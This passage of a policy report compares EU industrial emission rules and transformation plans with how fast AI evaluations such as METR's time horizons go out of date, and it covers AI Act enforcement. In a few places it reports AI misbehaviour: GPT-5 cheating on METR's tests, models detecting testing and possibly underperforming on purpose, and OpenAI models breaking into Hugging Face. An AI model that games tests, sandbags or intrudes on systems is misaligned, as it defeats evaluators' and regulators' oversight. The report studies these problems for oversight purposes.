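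The 563 projects in the annual report have a similar bias. More than 70 per cent received EU funding, mainly because such projects have to report their results, so they are easier to find. The concentration in steel, chemicals and cement may partly reflect where the EU spends its research money. Swerim expects that future EU-funded projects will have to register their techniques with INCITE. This would add entries but worsen the bias unless privately funded companies also joined.

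INCITE's capacity also limits how many BREFs it can help with. Ten people wrote its annual report, including all three people who wrote the steel report, so it probably has only a few specialists for each sector. Between May 2025 and October 2026, the centre planned or held workshops on three individual sectors, or about two a year. That is roughly enough for the current pace of BREF reviews, but INCITE would need to work about twice as fast to keep up with an eight-year cycle.

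## Transformation plans and extra time for rebuilding plants

A steelmaker that wants to use hydrogen instead of coke has to build a new plant, which costs far more and takes far longer than adding a filter. Two articles of the 2024 directive deal with rebuilding on this scale. Article 27d requires operators to publish a plan for how their plants will change by 2050. Article 27e lets an authority give a plant up to eight years, instead of the usual four, to meet new BAT conclusions while the operator rebuilds it. The Commission proposed abolishing the plans in December 2025 and the member states agreed in June 2026, so operators may never have to write them. The member states want to keep the extra time.

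### Who has to write a plan, and when

Operators in energy-intensive sectors have until 30 June 2030 to prepare their transformation plans. These sectors are energy, metals, minerals, chemicals, and pulp and paper, which include power plants, refineries, steelworks, cement works and glassworks. Some activities not usually considered energy-intensive, such as electroplating, are included because the directive lists them under metals. Battery factories and metal ore mines are also included, but they are new to the directive and may have until September 2034.

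Other industrial sectors, such as waste treatment and food, have no fixed date for writing a transformation plan. Their operators must write one when the authority reviews their permit after new BAT conclusions, but only if the Commission publishes those conclusions after 1 January 2030. If new conclusions for waste incineration came out in late 2029, operators would not have to write a plan in that round. If the next conclusions followed in late 2037 and authorities took four years to review permits, some operators would write their first plan in late 2041, more than halfway through the period it is supposed to cover. Pig and poultry farms need no plan at all.

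A plan must explain how the operator will transform the plant between 2030 and 2050 to contribute to a clean, circular and climate-neutral economy. A company with several plants in one member state can write a single plan covering them all and can refer to documents it has already prepared under other EU laws. This saves paperwork, but a company-wide plan may contain little detail about any one site. Unless the detailed rules prevent this, a steel company could promise to halve its total emissions without naming the furnaces it intends to close.

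### What the auditor checks

The plan is part of the plant's environmental management system, the set of goals, indicators and procedures a company uses to manage its environmental effects. The operator hires an accredited auditor or a licensed environmental verifier, who must check the plans of energy-intensive plants by 30 June 2031. The operator must publish the plan, any updates and the audit result online free of charge, but may black out confidential business information.

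The auditor checks the plan against a list of required information. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council call the plans "indicative documents" that operators prepare under their own responsibility. A cement works might state in its plan that it will capture its carbon dioxide from 2038. The auditor would check whether the plan contains the required information about the project, but Article 27d does not require anyone to check in 2038 whether the equipment exists. The operator would break no law by dropping the project. An auditor must return at least every three years to check whether the company is carrying out its management system, but could hardly fault the company for departing from an indicative plan.

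The plans' usefulness therefore depends largely on what information they must contain. Article 27d required the Commission to list this information by 30 June 2026 in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block, and to review the list by the end of 2034. A demanding list might include techniques, dates, investment decisions and expected emissions, which would let residents compare the 2030 plan with the plant in 2035. A short list would let companies publish plans that are little more than promotional material.

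By the deadline, the Commission had proposed abolishing the plans. The member states had endorsed the idea six days before the deadline, so a delegated act would have had little purpose. Without one, operators can't know what a valid plan contains, and auditors have nothing to check plans against.

### How a plant can get eight years

Article 27e applies only to "deep industrial transformation". The operator must make a major change to the design or technology of all or part of the plant, or replace it with a new one. The change must allow an "extremely substantial reduction" in greenhouse gases, in line with climate neutrality. It must also do at least as well as the techniques in the BAT conclusions on other environmental effects. The definition sets no percentage for the greenhouse gas reduction. Making iron with hydrogen produced with clean electricity would probably qualify, but an authority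 would find it harder to decide on a furnace that will run on natural gas for ten years before switching to hydrogen.

The article can be used in two ways. If the operator is rebuilding the plant, the authority updates the permit but can give the plant up to eight years from the publication of the conclusions to comply. The permit must describe the project and the emission levels and resource efficiency it will achieve, with a timeline and milestones. If the operator will close the plant and replace it within eight years, the authority may skip the permit update, provided the old permit contains a closure plan with dates. In either case, the operator reports its progress every year, and the authority must make sure the plant causes no significant pollution in the meantime.

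The project must also appear in the operator's transformation plan. An operator that wants extra time therefore has to turn part of an indicative plan into commitments in its permit. Authorities could not fine an operator merely for abandoning its plan, but they should be able to enforce these commitments like other permit conditions, so missing a milestone could lead to a fine.

However, Article 27e does not specify whether a missed milestone ends the extra time. A careful authority would settle this in the permit, for example by ending the extension if the operator has not ordered its new furnace by a certain date. Such a condition matters most when the operator has promised to close the plant, because without it the plant could still be running after eight years under a permit that nobody has updated.

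Another weakness of the wording is that the authority can extend the deadline for a whole plant when the transformation involves only part of it. A steelworks that replaces one of its two blast furnaces might ask for four more years for the other furnace and the coke ovens as well. The authority can refuse, and it should normally limit any extension to the equipment that the operator is about to replace.

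### The dates for a steelworks

The steel review began in March 2026, and December 2030 is about the earliest realistic date for new conclusions. If the Commission publishes them then, the timetable for an existing steelworks looks like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Commission published the present conclusions |
| 30 June 2030 | Operator's transformation plan is due |
| December 2030 | Commission publishes new conclusions |
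| 30 June 2031 | Deadline for the audit of the plan |
| December 2034 | Ordinary deadline for the plant to comply |
| 1 September 2036 | Latest start of several new permit rules for existing plants |
| December 2038 | Latest deadline with extra time, or for replacing the plant |

The operator would still have a good idea of the new conclusions when it finishes its plan, because the forum's opinion on them would already be public.

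With extra time, the steelworks could keep limits based on the 2012 conclusions for almost 27 years after their publication, compared with almost 23 under the ordinary deadline. By the end of the extension, the data behind those limits would be at least 28 years old. For a sector with a five-year review and an eight-year cycle, the extension would raise the maximum age of the data from 16 years to 20. On an eight-year cycle, the next steel conclusions would also appear in December 2038, so a plant might meet one standard just as the Commission replaced it.

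It isn't clear how the extension fits with the fixed date in 2036, and a court might have to decide. Authorities must set the strictest achievable limits for all existing plants from 1 September that year at the latest, and Article 27e makes no exception. An operator with time until 2038 could argue that the extension is a special rule and that its old limits apply until then. The authority could reply that, according to the preamble, plants should comply by the fixed date "at the absolute latest". One way to reconcile the two rules would be to require the strictest limit the old furnace can achieve within the 2012 range from 2036, and to apply the new range only in 2038.

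### Whether this reduces the delay or adds to it

A transformation plan sets out what one plant will do next. Article 27d is the only part of the reform that makes nearly every industrial operator plan beyond the conclusions in force. The plans could also help the Seville bureau. If half of Europe's steelmakers announced they would close their blast furnaces by 2038, the working group could spend less time on blast furnaces and schedule a partial review for after the new plants had produced some data.

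But a plan does not tighten emission limits. An operator with no ambition can write one, pass the audit and keep operating under the 2012 conclusions. The two articles' only direct effect on emission limits is that some plants may keep their old limits for longer.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what the operator would have done without it. Suppose a steelworks emits 1,000 tonnes of dust a year. Filters that meet the new conclusions would cut this to 700 tonnes, and a new plant without a blast furnace would emit 200. These invented figures allow a comparison of total emissions over the 16 years from December 2034 to December 2050.

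| What the operator does | Total dust (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Fits filters in 2034 and still replaces the furnace in 2038 | 5,200 |
| Gets extra time and replaces the furnace in 2038 | 6,400 |
| Fits filters in 2034 and keeps the furnace | 11,200 |
| Gets extra time, abandons the project in 2038 and fits filters in 2042 | 13,600 |

A company that has just paid for new filters wants to use them for many years, so it may keep its blast furnace running through the 2040s. In that case, the extension prevents 4,800 tonnes of dust emissions and a large amount of carbon dioxide. If the company would have replaced the furnace in 2038 anyway, the extension adds 1,200 tonnes of dust with no benefit. If the project fails, the outcome for residents is the worst in the table.

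Suppose the authority believes that the company would otherwise fit filters and keep the furnace. If p is the probability that the company completes the project, extra time reduces expected emissions when:

6,400p + 13,600(1 − p) < 11,200

This gives p > 1/3, which is a fairly low threshold, and including carbon dioxide would lower it further. But the result depends on the invented figures and on the assumption that a failed project is discovered only in year eight. Annual reports and milestones should reveal most failures sooner, which makes the extension less risky. An authority can reduce the risk further by checking whether the company has financing and an electricity connection before granting the extension.

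The extra time is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, as long as authorities end it when a project stalls. The transformation plans alone would do little to fix outdated limits.

### Deployment has become the main obstacle

Companies already have many of the technologies they need. *Europe's industrial transformation*, published by the European Environment Agency on 20 October 2026, concludes that the main challenge is now to use them on a large scale. It attributes delays in investment to funding gaps, insufficient infrastructure, high energy costs, weak demand and supply-chain problems.

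Industrial releases of key air pollutants have more than halved in the last 10 to 15 years, but carbon dioxide emissions per tonne of steel and cement have barely changed in 15 years. Total greenhouse gas emissions from industry have still fallen substantially, and the European Environment Agency infers that much of this reduction did not come from a fundamental shift to low-carbon processes. One would expect this pattern from permits that limit dust and nitrogen oxides but generally leave carbon dioxide to the emissions trading system, because companies can meet such limits by cleaning the exhaust gas from an old process.

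If deployment is the problem, faster BREF reviews can solve only part of it. Even if new steel conclusions described hydrogen-based ironmaking perfectly, a steelmaker without affordable electricity would still keep its blast furnace. Extra time helps such a company more directly, because it does not have to pay for filters on the old furnace while it waits to build the new one. But the same obstacles also delay projects. A steelworks with an extension until 2038 will miss that deadline if the power line it needs arrives in 2040. An authority therefore has good reason both to grant the time and to ask for evidence that the power line is coming.

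Specific plans could help grid companies and governments see which sites expect to need hydrogen, and in what year. Operators will not always know this in 2030, which is one argument for keeping the plans indicative. A binding plan would encourage companies to promise only what they were sure to deliver.

The European Environment Agency doubts that environmental regulation, carbon prices and better infrastructure will be enough for industries that face strong foreign competition. It recommends an industrial policy that also protects these industries during the transition, creates markets for clean products and moves production towards areas where Europe has strengths, none of which a permit can do.

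### What the simplification proposal would change

On 10 December 2025, the European Commission proposed amending several environmental laws to reduce paperwork. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would abolish the transformation plans and loosen the rules on environmental management systems. The member states agreed their own version on 24 June 2026, and the full text is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

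| Subject | 2024 directive | European Commission, 2025 | Council of the European Union, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation plans | Required | Abolished | Abolished |
| Deadline for management systems | 1 July 2027 for most plants | Moved to 2030 | 1 July 2030 for most plants |
| External audit | By 1 July 2027, then at least every three years | Abolished | Abolished, but countries may require audits of uncertified systems |
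| Publication | Relevant information online, with EU rules on what to include | EU rules on what to include abolished | Duty to publish abolished |
| Inventory of hazardous chemicals | Required, with a study of safer alternatives | Abolished | Narrower version, due by 1 July 2030 |
| Number of systems | One for each plant | One can cover a company's plants in a country | One can cover a company's plants in a country |

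The European Commission expects the end of compulsory audits to have a negligible effect on the environment, because voluntary schemes such as ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, already include them. This argument applies only to companies that belong to such a scheme, and the member states' version lets countries deal with other companies. Companies and others had also warned that there were too few auditors. For the plans, the list of changes gives only the general reasons of simpler requirements and less administrative work.

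The Council of the European Union would keep Article 27e but no longer require the project to appear in a transformation plan. Companies would no longer have to plan ahead, but could still stay on old limits for longer. The public would lose less information about plants that get extra time, because their permits would still have to contain the timeline and milestones, and authorities must publish permits. For all other plants, the public and the Seville bureau would lose a source of information about what operators intend to do. Climate plans that companies report under other laws might fill some of the gap, though not necessarily for each plant.

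Other parts of the proposal would make rebuilding easier. The directive now covers the production of "pig iron or steel", and pig iron comes from blast furnaces. Some newer processes make a different intermediate product, which has raised doubts about whether the directive covers them. The proposal would delete the word "pig", which would settle which rules apply to a steelworks' replacement plant. Combustion plants that burn gas with more than 20 per cent hydrogen would no longer have to meet certain fixed limits for nitrogen oxides, because burning more hydrogen produces more of them. In the member states' version, these plants' total annual emissions could not exceed what the limits for natural gas would allow.

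The proposal would also phase in the 2024 directive's new rules on hazardous substances, soil and groundwater monitoring, and laboratory quality. The directive set no transition period for these three rules, so authorities would have to start revising every industrial permit in July 2026, according to the European Commission. Phasing them in would leave officials more time for permits that need new emission limits.

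The member states' position is a mandate for negotiations with Parliament and does not change the law until both institutions adopt the same text. *Plenary round-up* (2026), a summary by Parliament's research service, EPRS, lists "Environment – Omnibus VIII" on the agenda of Parliament's second plenary session in October 2026. "Omnibus" is the EU's term for a package that amends several laws at once.

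The 2024 directive's deadlines for management systems and plans stand unless an amendment takes effect first. A company that hires an auditor now may be paying for a check that the EU will soon stop requiring. Many companies will probably wait, especially because their governments were late in writing these duties into national law.

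## How quickly methods for evaluating AI models go out of date

Steelmaking changes so slowly that conclusions from 2012 still describe much of what happens in a steelworks. AI models change much faster, and many evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, stop being useful within a year or two. METR, a nonprofit, runs one of the best-known evaluations, a set of software tasks. It had to enlarge the set after ten months and add much harder tasks ten months after that, whereas reviewing a single BREF may take four years.

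Measurements also stay useful for longer in industrial regulation than in AI evaluation. A milligram of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre means the same in 2026 as it did in 2012, so inspectors can still measure emissions against an old limit, even if it is now too lax. An AI test can stop working once models solve nearly all its tasks, because a strong model and a much stronger one then get almost the same score.

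### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

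To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50 per cent chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The horizon for an 80 per cent chance of success is only 26 minutes on the same curve, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

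*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable, because METR measured the second on new, harder tasks. Together they imply about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is slower than the reported rate, possibly because models get lower readings on the harder tasks than they would have on the old ones.

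The horizon estimates are quite uncertain. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) wrote that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the true horizon could often be half or twice the estimate. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual professionals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong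 too.

A doubling of the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than those in the set will follow the same pattern.

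### Tasks become too easy

METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. It had enlarged the set in January, but that helped only briefly. In early March, after METR corrected a calculation error, its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated, meaning the model solved so many tasks that the rest could barely measure its ability. On 8 May, a little over three months after releasing the enlarged set, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

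It is hard to predict how long a set of test tasks will remain useful. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon of any model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her guess was much too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her first guess, though METR measured it on harder tasks.

Replacing tasks also makes new models harder to compare with old ones. When METR introduced the enlarged set, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR (2026) reported that some of the others were no longer publicly available, and that very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A regulator comparing a new model with an old one might therefore have to use results from two different tests.

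Longer tasks take more work to create. Having two people each complete 50 tasks of 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of specialist work before an evaluator has tested any model. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, but for 29 per cent of the tasks Nguyen and Fithian studied, it had no usable human times and relied on an expert's value instead. At the present rate, horizons would double five more times in a year and a half, from 27 hours to 864. A person working full-time would need about five months to complete one 864-hour task, which is longer than the horizon would take to double again.

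The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly scores can rise even when the tasks stay the same. It contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100.

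In October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That would be a rise from about 6 successes to 95 on the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues kept private for scoring. If the score kept rising by 3 percentage points a month, it would reach 100 per cent in the middle of 2028, less than three years after the index came out. Progress may slow before then, because the remaining projects are probably the hardest.

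The index has lasted longer than METR's enlarged task set partly because its first scores were so close to zero, but those scores barely separated one AI system from another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added a second measure that ranks systems much as chess ratings rank players, using evaluators' comparisons of two systems' work on the same project. This ranking can remain useful after models overtake the human professionals, as long as evaluators can still tell which work is better.

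### Elicitation, scoring and validity

Even a good set of tasks can give a misleading result if the evaluator doesn't bring out the model's full ability, for example with better prompts or tools. Doing this is called elicitation. METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks. It chooses the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, then fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Developers keep improving these tools, so an evaluator that used the 2025 versions could seriously underestimate a model from 2026.

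Scores also depend on the settings used in a test. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort on the Remote Labor Index, and the model might well have scored lower at a lower setting. METR checks whether each model had a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. A budget that was more than enough for earlier models may be too small for a new one that works longer on a problem. An evaluator that gets any of this wrong will usually make the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

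Scoring methods need updating as models find new ways to pass tests without doing the work. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR now looks for suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the runs it flags.

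Automatic scoring also suits only some kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to having people judge the work as a whole. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time, but people have to repeat the evaluation for every new model.

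Tests that rely on human judgement are still difficult for the best models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. Evaluators can therefore still find tests that models don't pass, but these take more human work than automatically scored ones.

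AI cannot yet do much of that work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. If models improve much further, evaluators may be able to replace old tasks faster.

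A test can also lose its validity, meaning that it no longer measures what its designers intended. Models increasingly show signs of detecting when they are being tested. If a model behaves better in a test than in ordinary use, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. A model could also deliberately underperform. METR looked for this in GPT-5 and thought it unlikely. A test that was valid for earlier models may not be valid for a new one, so evaluators have to check again for each new model.

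Publishing the tasks creates a similar problem, because developers may train a model on them, deliberately or not. METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private, and Mazeika and colleagues released only 10 of their 240 projects. Publishing a BREF, by contrast, does not make it less useful.

### A biology trial and the models that replaced those it tested

Some questions need slower methods. A model may answer expert questions about biology very well without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory, where practical skill matters as much as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this directly with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference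 to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial is good evidence about those models, though a study of 153 people can miss a moderate effect, especially if few people in either group complete the tasks. By the time it was published in February 2026, developers had released much newer models. METR had added models including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 to its list in April and July 2025, and it added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's estimates rose from about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, added in August 2025, to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, roughly five times as long.

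The newer models would not necessarily have helped the novices five times as much, because METR's tasks are mostly about software and a better model still can't do physical lab work. But this trial doesn't rule out that Opus 4.6 would have made a difference. Reassuring results go out of date sooner than worrying ones, because if a trial finds that a model gives a large benefit, newer models would probably help at least as much.

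A smaller experiment can be faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. METR could repeat the task with other models, at least until the models became so good at it that the human made no difference. Even this pilot came out three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

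### Four years at METR's rate

The new limit for a BREF review is four years, or 48 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would double about 13 times in that period:

2^(48 / 3.6) ≈ 10,000

The table applies the same calculation to some shorter periods.

| Period | Length | Growth in time horizons at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of one new model | At least 1 to 2 weeks | Less than 10 per cent |
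| Mid-2025 to publication of the biology trial | About 8 months | About 5 times |
| One METR task set to the next | About 10 months | About 7 times |
| First Remote Labor Index score to Anthropic's | 13 months | About 12 times |
| BREF review at the new limit | 4 years | About 10,000 times |

The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast. Over four years, a doubling time 10 per cent longer would lower the factor to about 4,500, and one 10 per cent shorter would raise it to about 29,000. A horizon 10,000 times as long as 27 hours would be about 135 years of full-time work. Nobody can time a person on a task that long, so METR would have to change its measure long before then.

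If the EU had begun a BREF-style review of AI tests in March 2025, when METR first published its time horizons, the 2012 guidance would have put the kick-off meeting around August 2025 and the end of data collection in February 2026. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours came in May 2026, after the cut-off for new data but while the bureau would still have been writing its draft. The final meeting would have been between November 2026 and April 2027, after METR had moved on to harder tasks. These dates assume that the review kept to schedule, which recent reviews have not done.

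The comparison is unfair to the Seville bureau, because METR can change its tasks whenever it likes. But it shows that a legal document listing particular AI tasks would probably be out of date before it took effect.

### What goes out of date more slowly

Good research methods last much longer than the tasks used to test models. Randomly assigning people to groups, registering the plan in advance and using independent judges would make as much sense for testing a model in 2030 as they did in the biology trial. The statistics behind time horizons come from item response theory, which education researchers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a framework for measuring reading ability already used METR's basic idea of linking ability to a scale people can understand.

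They also suggest questions to ask about any test of this kind, including one with completely new tasks. For example, an evaluator can ask whether the tasks represent real work and whether the time humans take on them predicts which ones the AI will find hard. Human time predicts this well overall for METR's software tasks, but an earlier METR study found only a weak link for tasks that involved understanding videos.

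Thorough documentation lets others check results. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so Nguyen and Fithian could fit a different statistical model to the same results. After rescaling, their measure of each AI model's ability was almost identical to METR's. They questioned whether the hours had a consistent meaning but did not dispute the exponential growth. ErnestScribbler could also rerun the analysis and asked METR for the additional data needed to test the remaining bias.

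Reporting uncertainty becomes more important as a test approaches its limit. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which shows that the test can hardly measure such a capable model. The 12-hour figure alone would look precise. Requiring evaluators to publish this interval every time would also give regulators an early sign that the tasks need replacing.

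Independent evaluation matters for every model, even as the tasks change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can't fully check the conclusions, but they can see how much they have to take on trust.

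An evaluator also depends on the developer for information about the model. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI a list of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Most questions about access, training and monitoring will probably apply to later models too. But METR expected to need considerable further work to extend its approach to more capable models, and even a well-documented test by an independent evaluator can be too easy.

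## Which parts of the process could keep AI evaluation rules current

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to use up-to-date tests but doesn't name any, so its wording goes out of date slowly. The difficulty is deciding which tests are good enough at a given time. Partial reviews, a centre that publishes findings between revisions, and a duty on developers to justify their methods would all help with that. Copying the whole BREF process would not, because a review takes four years and many AI tests stop being useful sooner than that.

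### What the law requires in 2026

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause harm across the EU. The text of the law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires their developers to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

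A "standardised" test may not be "state of the art", because many people have to agree on a test before it becomes standardised, and by then a newer one may have overtaken it. The Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks as still in development, so some risks may have no standard protocol. It recommends the most rigorous and costly tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

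The Code of Practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 sets out one way to meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

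The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at the time. The state of the art is a more demanding standard than BAT, because it can include a test that only one developer has used, while a technique counts as BAT only if a whole sector could adopt it. The chapter lets a developer use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

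Under a definition like this, the duty changes without a vote when researchers publish a clearly better test, which keeps the Code current in principle. But nobody has to announce the change, so a developer and the regulator could disagree for months about whether the new test is now part of the state of the art. A BREF would settle that dispute, which the Code leaves open, but its text may be 20 years old.

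General requirements last longer than specific details. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. All three were out of date within 18 months. The same document also requires bringing out a model's abilities at least as well as a likely misuser could, and that requirement makes as much sense for their successors.

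The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is going out of date. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations to train it. The drafting experts assumed that the strictest duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or supplement it with measures of capability.

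### How fast each part of the rules can change

For most products, EU law fills in general duties with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies. The record for AI is poor. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request.

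By then, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in January 2027 and the first standard took as long, that standard would appear in June 2030.

The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, though the Code gives no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who manages risk inside a company and relates them to best practice in other safety-critical industries. Standards are the more obvious comparison for a voluntary code, but BREFs are a closer match for the problem of defining "best" as technology changes, because someone has to revisit the definition every few years.

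The table shows the ways of updating the rules, starting with the fastest.

| What changes | Who changes it | How often | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on one model's risks | Developer | At least every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if test methods improve materially | Regulator gets the update within five business days |
| Developer's safety framework | Developer | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner after a serious incident | Regulator gets the update within five business days |
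| Guidance and workshop reports | AI Office | No fixed interval | Probably months |
| Code of Practice | AI Office and outside experts | Review at least every two years | About a year for the first version |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | No fixed interval | 41 months for the first one on high-risk systems |
| AI Act | Parliament and Council | No fixed interval | First amendment adopted 22 months after publication |

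Developers control the two fastest ways to update the rules. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can issue guidance fairly quickly, but any route that involves wider participation takes at least a year. At the rate METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between reviews of the Code.

A developer can also skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment.

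### What the AI Office can do about an outdated test

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

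The AI Office could in principle tell a developer that its tests no longer reflect the state of the art and run better ones itself, but it has few people to do this. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafting experts had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. The EU also waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026).

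The regulator can also learn about problems late. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the break-in from a company blog post.

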